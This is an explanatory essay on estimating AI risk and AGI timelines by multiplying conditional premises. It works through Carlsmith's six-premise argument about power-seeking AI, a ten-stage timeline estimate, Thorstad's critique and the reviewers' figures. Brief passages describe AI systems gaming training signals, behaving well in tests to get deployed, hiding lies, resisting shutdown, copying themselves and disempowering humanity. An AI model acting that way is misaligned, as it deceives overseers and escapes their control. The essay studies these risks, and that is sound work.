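# Multiplying premises to estimate AI risk and AI timelines: two worked cases and their critics

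## How multiplying conditional premises works

To estimate the probability of a complicated event, a forecaster can break it into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. Two reports on advanced AI use this method. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used six steps and estimated a probability of about 5% that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, used ten steps and estimated a 0.4% probability that transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, will exist by 2043.

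An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys or drastically reduces humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith takes the idea from the philosopher Toby Ord. A future in which people survive but have permanently lost control to AI systems could also qualify.

Such an estimate is called a premise chain, and its steps are called premises or stages. The two chains concern different events and different dates, so they do not contradict each other outright. But critics have made much the same complaint about both, that multiplying the probabilities makes the final estimate too low.

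### Credences and the chain rule

There is no record of past transitions to advanced AI from which to calculate frequencies, so the probabilities in these chains are credences, or degrees of belief expressed as numbers. Someone who is 80% confident that something is true has a credence of 0.8 in it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayesian Epistemology*).

That credence is unconditional: it reflects everything the person now believes, including doubts about whether other things will happen first. A conditional probability, written P(B | A), is the probability of B on the supposition that A is true, whether or not anyone ever learns that A is true. The joint probability, P(A and B), is the probability that both hold. The ratio formula connects them:

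P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided that P(A) is not zero.

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Treating "A and B" as a single claim and repeating the move with a third claim gives the chain rule for three premises:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

Each further premise adds one more factor, conditional on everything before it.

The statistics tutorial *Probability of A and B (2 of 2)* illustrates the two-claim case with two cards drawn from an ordinary pack without putting the first one back. The probability that the first is an ace is 4/52. If it is, 3 of the remaining 51 cards are aces, so the second factor is 3/51. The probability that both cards are aces is the product, 1/221.

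To find the probability that two cards drawn from a pack are both aces, multiply 4/52 by 3/51. The second factor is 3/51 because it applies only when the first card was an ace, which leaves three aces among 51 cards. For someone who knows nothing about the first card, the probability that the second is an ace is 4/52, but using that unconditional figure here gives 1/169, which is about 30% too high.

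With cards, the first success makes the second less likely. In a forecast, the first event can make the second more likely, and multiplying their unconditional probabilities then gives too low a result. Suppose a person gives A and B a 50% probability each, but would give B 80% if A turned out to be true. The joint probability is 40%, while multiplying the unconditional figures gives 25%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report dependence in both directions among their own stages. They think the world is far more likely to build chip factories and power stations very quickly if it is on track to transformative AGI. They also think that being on that track raises the risk of war and restrictive regulation, which lowers the probability of avoiding a delay.

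The order of the premises does not affect the correct product, since P(A) × P(B | A) equals P(B) × P(A | B), but it does change the individual factors. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that a reader might prefer to ask how likely chip production is to expand given that no war or depression intervenes, rather than the reverse. A reader who reorders the stages this way has to estimate the affected factors again and cannot reuse the old percentages.

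### What remains open to dispute

The chain rule is a theorem, so critics can dispute only the probabilities being multiplied, or whether the premises together describe the event whose probability is wanted.

The theorem does constrain anyone who also estimates the probability of the final outcome directly. Suppose someone's premises multiply to 5%, the outcome requires all of them, and the same person directly estimates the outcome at 20%. Those credences are inconsistent. Philosophers often use betting to explain what is wrong with such inconsistency. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a person has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, and so is willing to pay $75 for a bet that wins $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a bet that wins $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets will win, so the person spends $105 to receive $100 and loses $5 whatever happens.

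The two estimates are inconsistent, so the person has to lower the direct estimate to 5%, raise some of the conditional probabilities, or do a bit of both. The mathematics doesn't determine which. Much of the argument over both AI chains is about whether direct estimates or conditional probabilities deserve more trust.

### When the product is only a lower bound

Carlsmith's six premises together amount to an existential catastrophe, because the last of them is the claim that humanity's loss of power would be one. Their joint probability is therefore the probability of catastrophe by one particular route. The full probability has a second part:

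P(catastrophe) = P(all six premises true) + P(catastrophe, with at least one premise false).

The second part is zero only if the catastrophe requires every premise. Otherwise the product is a lower bound.

Carlsmith accepts this, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070, the only kind his estimate covers. One of his premises is that there will be strong incentives to build the relevant systems, but he notes that people might build them without strong incentives, for example out of scientific curiosity. He would add "maybe" a percentage point or two for routes that do not strictly fit his premises, and he calls this adjustment especially unprincipled.

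How far the true probability could exceed the bound depends on how likely catastrophe is when some premise fails, which is nearly always the case when the product is small. If the product is 5% and catastrophe has a 5% probability in the other 95% of cases, the total is 9.75%, almost twice the product. Carlsmith adds one or two percentage points, which implies a probability of roughly 1% to 2% in those cases. That may well be right, but it is a separate judgement that the six premises don't support.

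Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, by contrast, present their stages as necessary. If they are right, there is no second part to add. If their list of ten stages missed a further requirement, the product would be too high. They name two errors that could undermine their framework, neglecting parallel paths and using unconditional probabilities, and argue that they have committed neither.

The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on a discussion site for effective altruists, calls a model of a disaster conjunctive if the disaster needs several conditions at once, and disjunctive if any one of several conditions is enough. In a conjunctive model, the disaster can be no more probable than its least probable condition. In a disjunctive model, it can be no less probable than its most probable condition. The page classes Carlsmith's model as conjunctive. Its disjunctive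 example comes from Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who argues that many separate conditions could each bring about ruin. The page also gives a mixed case, in which a disaster occurs if C1 and C2 are both true, or if C3 is. Multiplying only C1 and C2 in that case gives a lower bound on the disaster's probability.

A forecast can depend a good deal on which outcome the forecaster breaks into steps. Suppose there are six independent ways for something to go wrong, each with a probability of 10%. Safety requires avoiding all six, so it is now the outcome with the long chain of conditions, and its probability is 0.9^6, or about 53%. The probability of disaster is about 47%, although no single route to it looked likely.

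### How quickly products shrink

The table shows what a chain yields when every stage has the same conditional probability.

| Probability of each stage | 5 stages | 6 stages | 10 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59% | 53% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 26% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

A forecaster who is fairly confident of each of ten stages, at 80%, gets an overall probability of 11%, and one who gives each stage 50% gets about one in a thousand. These figures come from multiplication alone and don't depend on any facts about AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that a framework of ten multiplied probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and treat this as a reason to ask whether the framework is fair.

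A small product can be correct. If a project faces ten hurdles and has a one-in-five chance of failing at each, given that it cleared the ones before, it will usually fail. Splitting a stage into more stages doesn't lower the product if the probabilities are right, since a stage with a probability of 64% can become two stages of 80% each. But if a forecaster gives each half the 64% that seemed reasonable for the whole, the product of the two falls to 41%.

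One way to compare chains of different lengths is the geometric mean per stage, which is the probability that would yield the same product if every stage had it. For a chain of n stages, it is the nth root of the product. This is about 61% for Carlsmith's original estimate and about 58% for the ten-stage one.

These averages are close, although the two results differ by a factor of about twelve. Ten stages at Carlsmith's average would yield 0.7%, and six stages at the average of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would yield 3.6%. Most of the gap between 5% and 0.4% therefore comes from the number of stages, and little of it from greater pessimism at the typical stage. This doesn't settle whether ten is the right number for the second question, since the average depends on how finely a forecaster divides the problem. The average also doesn't show the spread. The ten stages range from 16% to 95%, and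 the 16% stage alone keeps the product from exceeding 16%, whatever the other nine are.

The same calculation gives the average probability per stage needed for a different answer. Ten stages must average about 79% for a product of 10%, and about 93% for a product of 50%. Carlsmith's move from 5% to just over 10% corresponds to an increase in the average across his six premises from 61% to about 68%.

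### Why forecasters break a question up

The usual argument for decomposition is that people know more about the parts of a hard question than about the whole. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) opens with the example of estimating the yearly circulation of a proposed magazine on raising exotic animals. Most people would say they have no idea, but would still place it between a thousand and 100 million. They therefore have some relevant knowledge, and a good breakdown can help them use it. In 1968, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa called decomposition "the spirit of decision analysis."

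MacGregor and Armstrong tested when decomposition improves estimates. They randomly assigned 280 people either to estimate quantities directly or to estimate components and combine them. They measured error as the factor by which an estimate missed the true value. Decomposition reduced the error for five of the six large quantities, about which people were very uncertain. For the number of car accidents in the United States each year, the typical error fell from a factor of 93 to a factor of less than 2. Decomposition increased the error for three of the four smaller quantities. For the yearly number of Argentine immigrants to the United States, the typical error rose from a factor of about 5 to a factor of about 47.

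They say decomposition should help when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier to estimate, and the errors in the parts are not strongly positively correlated. The last condition matters because errors in the same direction compound. Two components that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high.

This evidence is about quantities one can look up in an almanac, and it applies only loosely to chains of premises. The probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 surely meets the first condition. It is much less clear that the parts are easier to judge, or that a forecaster who is too cautious about one premise will not be too cautious about the next.

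A chain of premises can be useful in an argument even if it is no more accurate than a direct estimate, because it shows where people disagree. Suppose two people both put the probability of catastrophe at 5%. One thinks there is a 10% chance that dangerous systems will exist by the deadline, and a 50% chance of disaster if they do. The other puts these chances at 50% and 10%. They disagree about both premises, so different evidence should change their minds. Carlsmith offers his numbers mainly to help people communicate and disagree more clearly than they could with a phrase like "significant risk", and he asks readers to hold them lightly.

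He also argues that compressing an argument into very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things must go a certain way for the conclusion to be true. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders similarly think their own chain helps to show the many futures in which AI makes great progress but still falls short of their definition. They also say the final figure surprised them and is much lower than their intuition would have suggested.

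Finally, a chain lets readers substitute their own numbers, as both reports suggest they do. Carlsmith's original estimate gives 65% to the first premise, that the relevant systems will become possible and affordable to build by 2070. A reader who would put it at 90% but accepts his other numbers gets about 7%. In the ten-stage chain, the lowest figure is 16%, for the cost of running human-level AI falling below $25 an hour. Raising that figure to 100% increases the result from 0.4% to only about 2.5%, so anyone who thinks the overall probability is 20% must disagree with several other stages too. Both substitutions assume that the remaining conditional probabilities stay the same, which is reasonable unless the new figure comes from a different view of how the later stages would go. Carlsmith's reviewers put their own numbers on all six of his premises, and so did a group of superforecasters,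 people selected for an unusually accurate record on short-range forecasting questions.

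## Carlsmith's six premises and their probabilities

Carlsmith wrote his report in April 2021 while working on existential risk at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, but the views and numbers in it are his own. He wanted to set out the core argument for worrying about misaligned AI as a complete chain of premises and say how likely he thought each one was. He chose 2070 as the deadline partly to remind readers that many of them, or their children, should expect to find out whether he was right.

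Carlsmith's estimate covers only AI systems that themselves seek power, so it leaves out much of what people fear from AI, such as a government using obedient AI systems to take control. A system that isn't trying to gain power can still do serious harm, but it has only the power it started with and won't resist when people try to stop it.

### APS systems and PS-alignment

The premises are about what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have three properties:

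- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

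Carlsmith deliberately made this standard less demanding than human-level ability at everything. Some systems that meet it might not be very threatening. The system can consist of many smaller systems working together, but it should be able to automate these tasks almost fully.

AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans by this definition, but it represents only the board and so has no strategic awareness. A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use those predictions in its plans. Carlsmith counts a system as planning if people can predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner, whether or not it "really" plans in some deeper sense.

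The other important term is PS-alignment (PS stands for power-seeking). Carlsmith calls an AI's behaviour misaligned if it is unintended and comes from a problem with its objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudges a share price has made an ordinary mistake, but one that moves the money into an account it controls, to serve some aim of its own, is misaligned.

A system is fully PS-aligned if it would not seek power in misaligned ways on any physically possible input. It is practically PS-aligned if it would not do so on any input it will in fact receive. Carlsmith compares the problem to hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. The employer pays Bob for his work and keeps him away from the company's bank account, and the law discourages theft. If Bob never gets a good opportunity to steal, he is like a practically PS-aligned system, even if he would empty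 the account given the chance.

People can therefore achieve practical alignment by limiting what a system can do or where it works, as well as by giving it good objectives. These limits can stop working even if the system's objectives stay the same. For example, keeping the password from Bob no longer helps if he becomes a good enough hacker.

### Timelines: 65%

The first premise is that by 2070 it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. Carlsmith spends little time on this premise, and his probability draws on research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. His data points include a model by Ajeya Cotra, which starts from the human brain, extrapolates trends in machine learning, and gives more than 65% to "transformative AI" by 2070. They also include the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median date for the first publicly known AGI was 2038 as of April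 2021.

He also cites a 2017 survey of experts. The median expert gave a probability of over 30% or over 50%, depending on the wording, that by 2066 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Yet the median for full automation of labour by the same year was only 3% or 10%. Carlsmith calls these answers notably inconsistent and gives the specific numbers little weight. He could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but he thinks a figure under 10% would be "weirdly confident".

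### Incentives: 80%

The second premise is that, if the first is true, there will be strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems. Carlsmith's main reason is that planning and strategic awareness are useful. Running a company, designing an experiment or winning an election involves choosing actions for their likely results while other people pursue their own plans.

He also counts two weaker pressures as incentives. The cheapest way to automate a task might produce an APS system, or APS properties might emerge on their own as developers make systems more sophisticated. Similarly, if people want tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones.

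The remaining 20% mostly covers the possibility that this kind of planning is unnecessary. Translation and protein classification don't seem to need it. People have often wrongly predicted which human abilities a machine will need for a task, and Carlsmith is wary of his own intuitions here. Companies might automate most work with collections of specialised tools, though that would not always make the premise false. One tool could propose business plans, another could predict their profits and a third could check their legality, and the combination might plan strategically even if none of its parts did.

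### Alignment difficulty: 40%

The third premise is that, given the first two, it will be much harder to build APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned after deployment than to build ones that would not be, but that are at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway.

Among Carlsmith's several reasons to expect trouble is that developers often train a system by rewarding a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system may find a way to score well without doing what they want. In one experiment, people trained a system to grasp an object by giving it feedback on what they saw, and it learned to move its hand so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

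Even a perfect measure might not be enough. Suppose developers train a system to find the exit of a maze, and every exit in training has a green arrow beside it. The system may learn to look for green arrows instead, and would then go to the wrong place in a maze where the arrow is somewhere else.

More capable systems add further problems. Developers may not understand how a system reaches its decisions, and a strategically aware system might behave well in tests because passing them gets it deployed, a problem engineers don't face when testing aeroplanes.

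The step from bad objectives to power-seeking depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any objective. A planner with problematic objectives will therefore by default have some reason to seek power. Carlsmith treats this as an empirical claim that may have exceptions. He imagines an AI running an electricity grid that wrongly supplies only one of two towns during a storm, but never considers plans for gaining control of anything else. Such a system is misaligned but much less dangerous. He says it would be great news for safety if developers could easily train systems to have this limitation.

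He gives the premise only 40% because practical alignment is such a flexible goal. Developers could build specialised systems, build systems that care only about the near future, or restrict what systems can access. He finds it plausible that training hard against visible power-seeking would help a lot, and he notes that 50 years is a long time for research. Successful deception also requires a system to care about what happens after its deployment, stand to gain from it, and escape detection by people looking for exactly this behaviour.

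Misaligned systems could look attractive even if they deceived no one. Their abilities might be so valuable that decision-makers become overconfident about controlling them, or knowingly take the risk to keep up with a competitor.

### High-impact failures: 65%

The fourth premise is that, given the first three, some deployed APS systems will receive inputs on which they seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways. Carlsmith suggests counting the impact as high if the systems together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, in 2021 dollars. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and somewhat more than the $770 billion he quotes for the Chernobyl nuclear disaster.

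He thinks the probability rises a lot if the earlier premises are true, because developers are then probably building dangerous systems that some people badly want to use. His analogy is a laboratory that breeds chimpanzees more intelligent than humans. The chimpanzees will design vaccines and military strategies in return for food and entertainment. They may be safe while they stay in the laboratory, but in a pandemic or a close election somebody will want their help, and each new use gives them more chances to seek power. As more countries and companies become able to build these AI systems, they are less likely to all be careful.

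Carlsmith puts 35% against the premise because it requires a failure that does a trillion dollars of damage. He expects a good number of warning shots, meaning early failures that people notice and contain, before one that large, so it would happen only if people had not responded to them adequately. The systems might also have limited abilities or short planning horizons, and companies have strong reasons to avoid disasters of this size.

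Warning shots do not completely reassure Carlsmith. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting when people would catch them, so visible failures could become rarer while the underlying problem remained.

### Disempowerment: 40%

The fifth premise is that, given the first four, some of this power-seeking will grow to the point of permanently disempowering almost all of humanity. This could happen even if many AI systems competed with one another and none ruled the world. Chimpanzees, for example, have very little say in what happens to them, even though no single human rules them.

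Carlsmith stresses that a trillion dollars of damage is far from a complete loss of human control. A system that seeks power may need money, computing power, factories and human helpers to get it, and it will face opponents with advanced AI of their own. Serious accidents could also prompt laws, recalls or international bans. He points out that high-profile accidents contributed to a decline in nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and that societies have largely refused to clone humans.

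Still, he thinks a world where the first four premises are true is already in dire trouble. Safer systems may be more expensive or less capable than dangerous ones, which would put cautious developers at a disadvantage. If AI capabilities advance very quickly, people will have little time to learn from one failure before the next.

### Catastrophe: 95%

The last premise is that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith says he hasn't thought about it much. The premise might be false if AI systems created a good future after taking over, perhaps because all sufficiently intelligent agents come to share good objectives, or because the systems' own lives would have value. He doubts that intelligence leads to good objectives. For example, an AI programmed to lose at chess won't start trying to win if it becomes more intelligent.

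Carlsmith thinks it might eventually be right for humans to share power with AI systems, especially if those systems are conscious, but he wants people to make that choice deliberately.

### The product

The running product shows how the probability falls as each premise is added.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% |
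| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

On these numbers, the probability that misaligned AI will cause more than a trillion dollars of damage by this route before 2070 is about 13.5%, whether or not anything worse follows. The alignment and disempowerment premises lower the product most. Raising either one to 100% and keeping the other five numbers would give 12.8%, while doing the same for the catastrophe premise would give only 5.4%.

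### How firmly Carlsmith holds the numbers

Carlsmith calls his estimate highly unstable. When he tried low-end and high-end values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. Inputs don't have to be very extreme to produce the wider range, since an average of 46% per premise gives 1% and an average of 86% gives 40%.

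He also names three ways in which an argument with many steps can mislead:

- People may fail to imagine properly that the earlier premises are true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are.
- People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises pushes the result down.
- The conclusion may be true even if some of the premises are false.

Because of the third, his product is only a lower bound. As a partial check on the others, he restated the argument in an appendix with fewer premises and in positive terms, and got consistent answers. But he had already settled on the six numbers by then, and he doubts the exercise removed much bias.

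Carlsmith has two other doubts about the argument as a whole. It describes a very specific way for the future to go, and he suspects that such visions usually turn out to be wrong. He also discusses these questions most often with friends and colleagues, many of whom are in his life because they share his concern. He tried to allow for both when choosing his numbers, but says this is difficult.

### Later versions of the estimate

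In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% but gave no revised probabilities for the six premises, so readers can't tell from the note which part of the argument he had come to find more convincing.

Carlsmith (2023), in *[Linkpost] Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, announced an edited version of the report, less than half as long, for the Oxford University Press volume *Essays on Longtermism*. In its conclusion he again gives a risk of more than 10%, this time of living to see humanity permanently lose power to AI systems against its will. He also thinks it more likely than not that powerful AI agents will become possible and affordable within his lifetime. That is consistent with his original estimate of 65%, although a lifetime is a less exact deadline than 2070.

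The chapter came out in 2025. Thorstad, who edited the volume with Hilary Greaves and Jacob Barrett, is a critic of the argument. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) takes its statement of the argument directly from the chapter, with the same six premises and 2070 deadline. He removes the conditions from the premises, which is harmless for his purposes because he doesn't multiply probabilities.

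### What today's AI agents imply for timelines and incentives

In 2021 Carlsmith thought it unclear whether language models such as GPT-3 did any planning. AI companies now sell agents, built on language models, that take a task in ordinary words, divide it into steps, carry out the steps with other software and change the plan when something fails. The first two premises are about APS systems, however, so these products need to be compared with his three conditions.

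A coding agent that runs a test, reads the error message and revises its approach seems to meet the planning condition, because it is choosing actions for their expected results. The user supplied the goal, but Carlsmith explicitly includes systems that plan only once someone has given them a task.

Strategic awareness is harder to establish. Current language models can explain what would happen if they had more computing power or if someone tried to turn them off. But an APS system must also use such knowledge when it plans, and answering questions well doesn't show that a model does this. Carlsmith anticipated that training on huge amounts of internet text would make it hard to keep a system ignorant of its own situation.

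The hardest condition to meet is advanced capability. An agent that could outperform the best human hackers without help would meet it, even if it were mediocre at everything else, but one that does most of a programmer's work under supervision would not. People can reasonably disagree about whether any system has reached that level by 2026.

But the premise has another 44 years to come true. Someone who accepts that today's agents plan and understand their situation, but still rejects the premise, has to believe that no such system will surpass the best humans in any field of this kind by 2070 at an affordable cost. A war, a lasting ban on AI development, or a technical barrier that nobody has yet met could prevent it, but these possibilities hardly seem to justify a 35% probability that the premise is false.

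Thorstad notes that critics can also question whether systems powerful enough to disempower humanity will be feasible by 2070. That question is reasonable, but the first premise requires less, because Carlsmith wrote it to include weaker systems. Doubts about whether AI could overpower humanity belong mainly under the disempowerment premise.

Commercial use is more relevant to incentives. Carlsmith's main doubt was that companies might automate valuable work without systems that plan, and the market for agents is evidence against this. Customers may not care about strategic awareness itself, but as with the flammable tables, companies have an incentive to build agents that are strategically aware in his sense if the cheapest way to build a useful agent is to start from a language model with broad knowledge of the world.

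Sales of present-day agents don't show that companies will want to deploy much more capable ones with little supervision. Accidents or strict liability laws could lead companies to return to narrower tools. So the evidence supports a probability above 80% for the incentives premise, but not certainty.

If a reader grants both premises completely, the four remaining numbers give:

40% × 65% × 40% × 95% = 9.9%.

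This is nearly twice the original product, with no other number changed. Putting both premises at 95% instead gives 8.9%. Even certainty about timelines and incentives would therefore fall just short of Carlsmith's 2022 figure of more than 10%, unless he also added the extra point or two for other routes.

Early progress might also change the other four numbers. One of Carlsmith's reasons for optimism about alignment was that researchers had 50 years to work on it. If APS systems arrive soon, researchers will have much less time, and there will be more years before 2070 for something to go wrong. But the first systems to meet his definition may be fairly easy to control, and he thinks early failures in weak systems would give people longer to prepare for stronger ones.

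### Does instrumental convergence support the later premises?

The success of AI agents does not show that they would seek power over people. Thorstad argues that the usual case for expecting them to do so depends on a much stronger form of instrumental convergence than anyone has established. He says supporters use instrumental convergence to defend both the alignment and high-impact failure premises.

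Even if power would help agents with many different goals, it doesn't follow that they would probably pursue it. Thorstad says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He thinks AI would cause an existential catastrophe in the way the argument describes only if a wide range of agents pursued power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. He calls this Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

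Ordinary misalignment is not enough to support that claim. An AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea has an undesirable goal, but nobody would expect it to take over the world. Thorstad accepts that training can produce bad goals and that these may be hard to detect. For example, one agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But this was a very simple system, and he argues that a model trained on text covering nearly all human knowledge is much less likely to make such mistakes. In his June 2026 paper, he writes that no existing example of this kind of error is nearly as severe as the argument requires.

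He also asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That answer is weak evidence about what powerful systems would do. Carlsmith had already written in 2021 that he expected advanced AI systems to understand the objectives people want them to pursue, and that the difficulty is getting them to pursue those objectives. A capable system with bad objectives would know the right answer to the question about tumours and have good reason to give it.

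Thorstad also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. They define the agent's power in a state, roughly, as how well it can expect to do from there when the rewards are uncertain. They prove that states with more options give the agent at least as much power as states with fewer, under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states.

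As a simplified example, suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or enter a room that offers a choice of three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to the four outcomes. In 18 of them the most valuable outcome is in the room, so an agent that always picks the best outcome avoids shutdown in three-quarters of the assignments.

Thorstad objects that such a count reveals little about the values an agent will have. Most ways of shuffling his own values would make him a criminal, but his upbringing did not pick them at random, and developers do not pick an AI's values at random either. He also imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. In the simplified case, nine such outcomes would make three-quarters of agents choose Dreamland over the room. A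 sophisticated agent would probably see that Dreamland is much the same as shutdown and value the two similarly, but then the number of available outcomes was never a good guide to its behaviour.

This is a good objection to drawing conclusions about real AI systems from the theorem, but it barely weakens Carlsmith's estimate, because he mentions the formal work only in passing and relies on the informal argument that power is useful.

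The objection about Catastrophic Goal Pursuit matters more, though perhaps less for high-impact failures than Thorstad suggests. A trillion dollars of damage is far short of world domination, and systems that steal money or copy themselves to avoid shutdown could together cause that much harm even if none would go as far as disempowering humanity. The objection is stronger against the disempowerment premise. Even there, Carlsmith needs only some misaligned systems to seek power, and humanity could lose control through the combined effect of many systems pursuing more modest goals.

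Carlsmith also allows for a lot of this kind of doubt. He lists instrumental convergence among the parts of the argument where his abstractions are most likely to mislead, and he gives the alignment premise only a 40% chance. Showing that the arguments for large-scale power-seeking are incomplete doesn't show that it won't happen, so Thorstad gives readers a reason to lower these numbers but doesn't establish by how much. If a reader halved the alignment and high-impact failure premises, to 20% and 32.5%, and kept Carlsmith's other numbers, the product would be about 1.3%. It would be about 2.5% if the reader also treated the timelines and incentives premises as certain.

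## What the reviewers and superforecasters answered

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review a draft of Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities for its premises. Carlsmith (2021) published ten of the reviews that December in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, along with some of his replies, and later added two more reviews. The twelve reviewers' estimates of the overall risk range from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

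### Who the reviewers were

Four of the twelve reviewers are philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Daniel Kokotajlo, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares are AI safety researchers, Ben Garfinkel had already analysed arguments about AI risk, and Eli Lifland is a forecaster. Leopold Aschenbrenner described himself as less steeped in the AI debate. The two anonymous reviewers are a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. An economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in the same form.

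Carlsmith explained that Open Philanthropy approached some of the reviewers because it expected them to disagree with the report, in one direction or the other, and wanted to hear the best objections. It also wanted reactions from thoughtful people with different backgrounds, and it sent a note inviting reviews to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford.

One reader of the published reviews was surprised by the lack of mainstream machine-learning researchers among the reviewers. Carlsmith replied that he would like to see more reviews from them, but their reactions in particular had not been a priority. This lack matters most for the alignment premise, which partly concerns what developers will be able to train systems to do. Open Philanthropy also chose some reviewers for their disagreement, so the reviews are much better for finding objections than for measuring what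 experts think.

Most reviewers filled in the same questionnaire. Open Philanthropy wanted only a rough sense of how likely each premise was. Carlsmith's numbers were in the report, and the form listed them again near the end, which may have pulled some answers towards his. Four reviewers gave the incentives premise exactly his 80%, and Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, accepted three of his six figures unchanged.

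### The full set of answers

The table is ordered from the lowest overall estimate to the highest. Each premise's probability is conditional on the premises to its left, except where noted. Reviewers did not have to calculate their overall estimate by multiplying these probabilities.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
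|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% (unclear) | 50% | no answer | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% (unclear) | under 0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
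| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | no answer | 95% (given timelines only) | 95% for the last three together | – | – | over 77% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |

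Carlsmith marks two of Anonymous 2's answers as doubtful. The timelines figure could be "more than 99%" or "more than 0.99%", and the reviewer may have misunderstood the catastrophe premise. Taken literally, the catastrophe answer means that permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity would almost certainly not be an existential catastrophe. The reviewer may instead have been estimating the chance of the whole sequence of events. Even if Carlsmith's 95% replaced that answer, the product would be well below 0.5%, because the reviewer's answer on disempowerment is so low.

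Wallace gave no estimate for catastrophe, but his first five figures multiply to 1.7%, close to his overall estimate of 2%. Kokotajlo's overall estimate of 65% is well above 44%, the product of his six answers. He attributes the gap partly to the multiple-stage fallacy, the alleged tendency of long chains of premises to produce estimates that are too low.

### How the differences compound

The next table shows the range of answers to each premise. The right-hand column leaves out the two reviewers with the lowest overall estimates, Thorstad and Anonymous 2, and the two with the highest, Kokotajlo and Soares.

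| Premise | All who answered | Middle eight reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 10% to over 99% | 10% to 90% |
| Incentives | 20% to 90% | 50% to 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.1% to 95% | 15% to 80% |
| High-impact failures | 10% to 95% | 10% to 95% |
| Disempowerment | under 1% to 95% | 20% to 90% |
| Catastrophe | under 0.1% to 98% | 50% to 98% |
| Overall | 0.00002% to over 77% | 0.4% to 30% |

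Leaving out four people removes most of the spread in answers about alignment, disempowerment and catastrophe, but hardly changes the spread for timelines or high-impact failures. The middle eight people's overall estimates still differ by a factor of about 75, although their answers to any single premise differ by less than a factor of ten.

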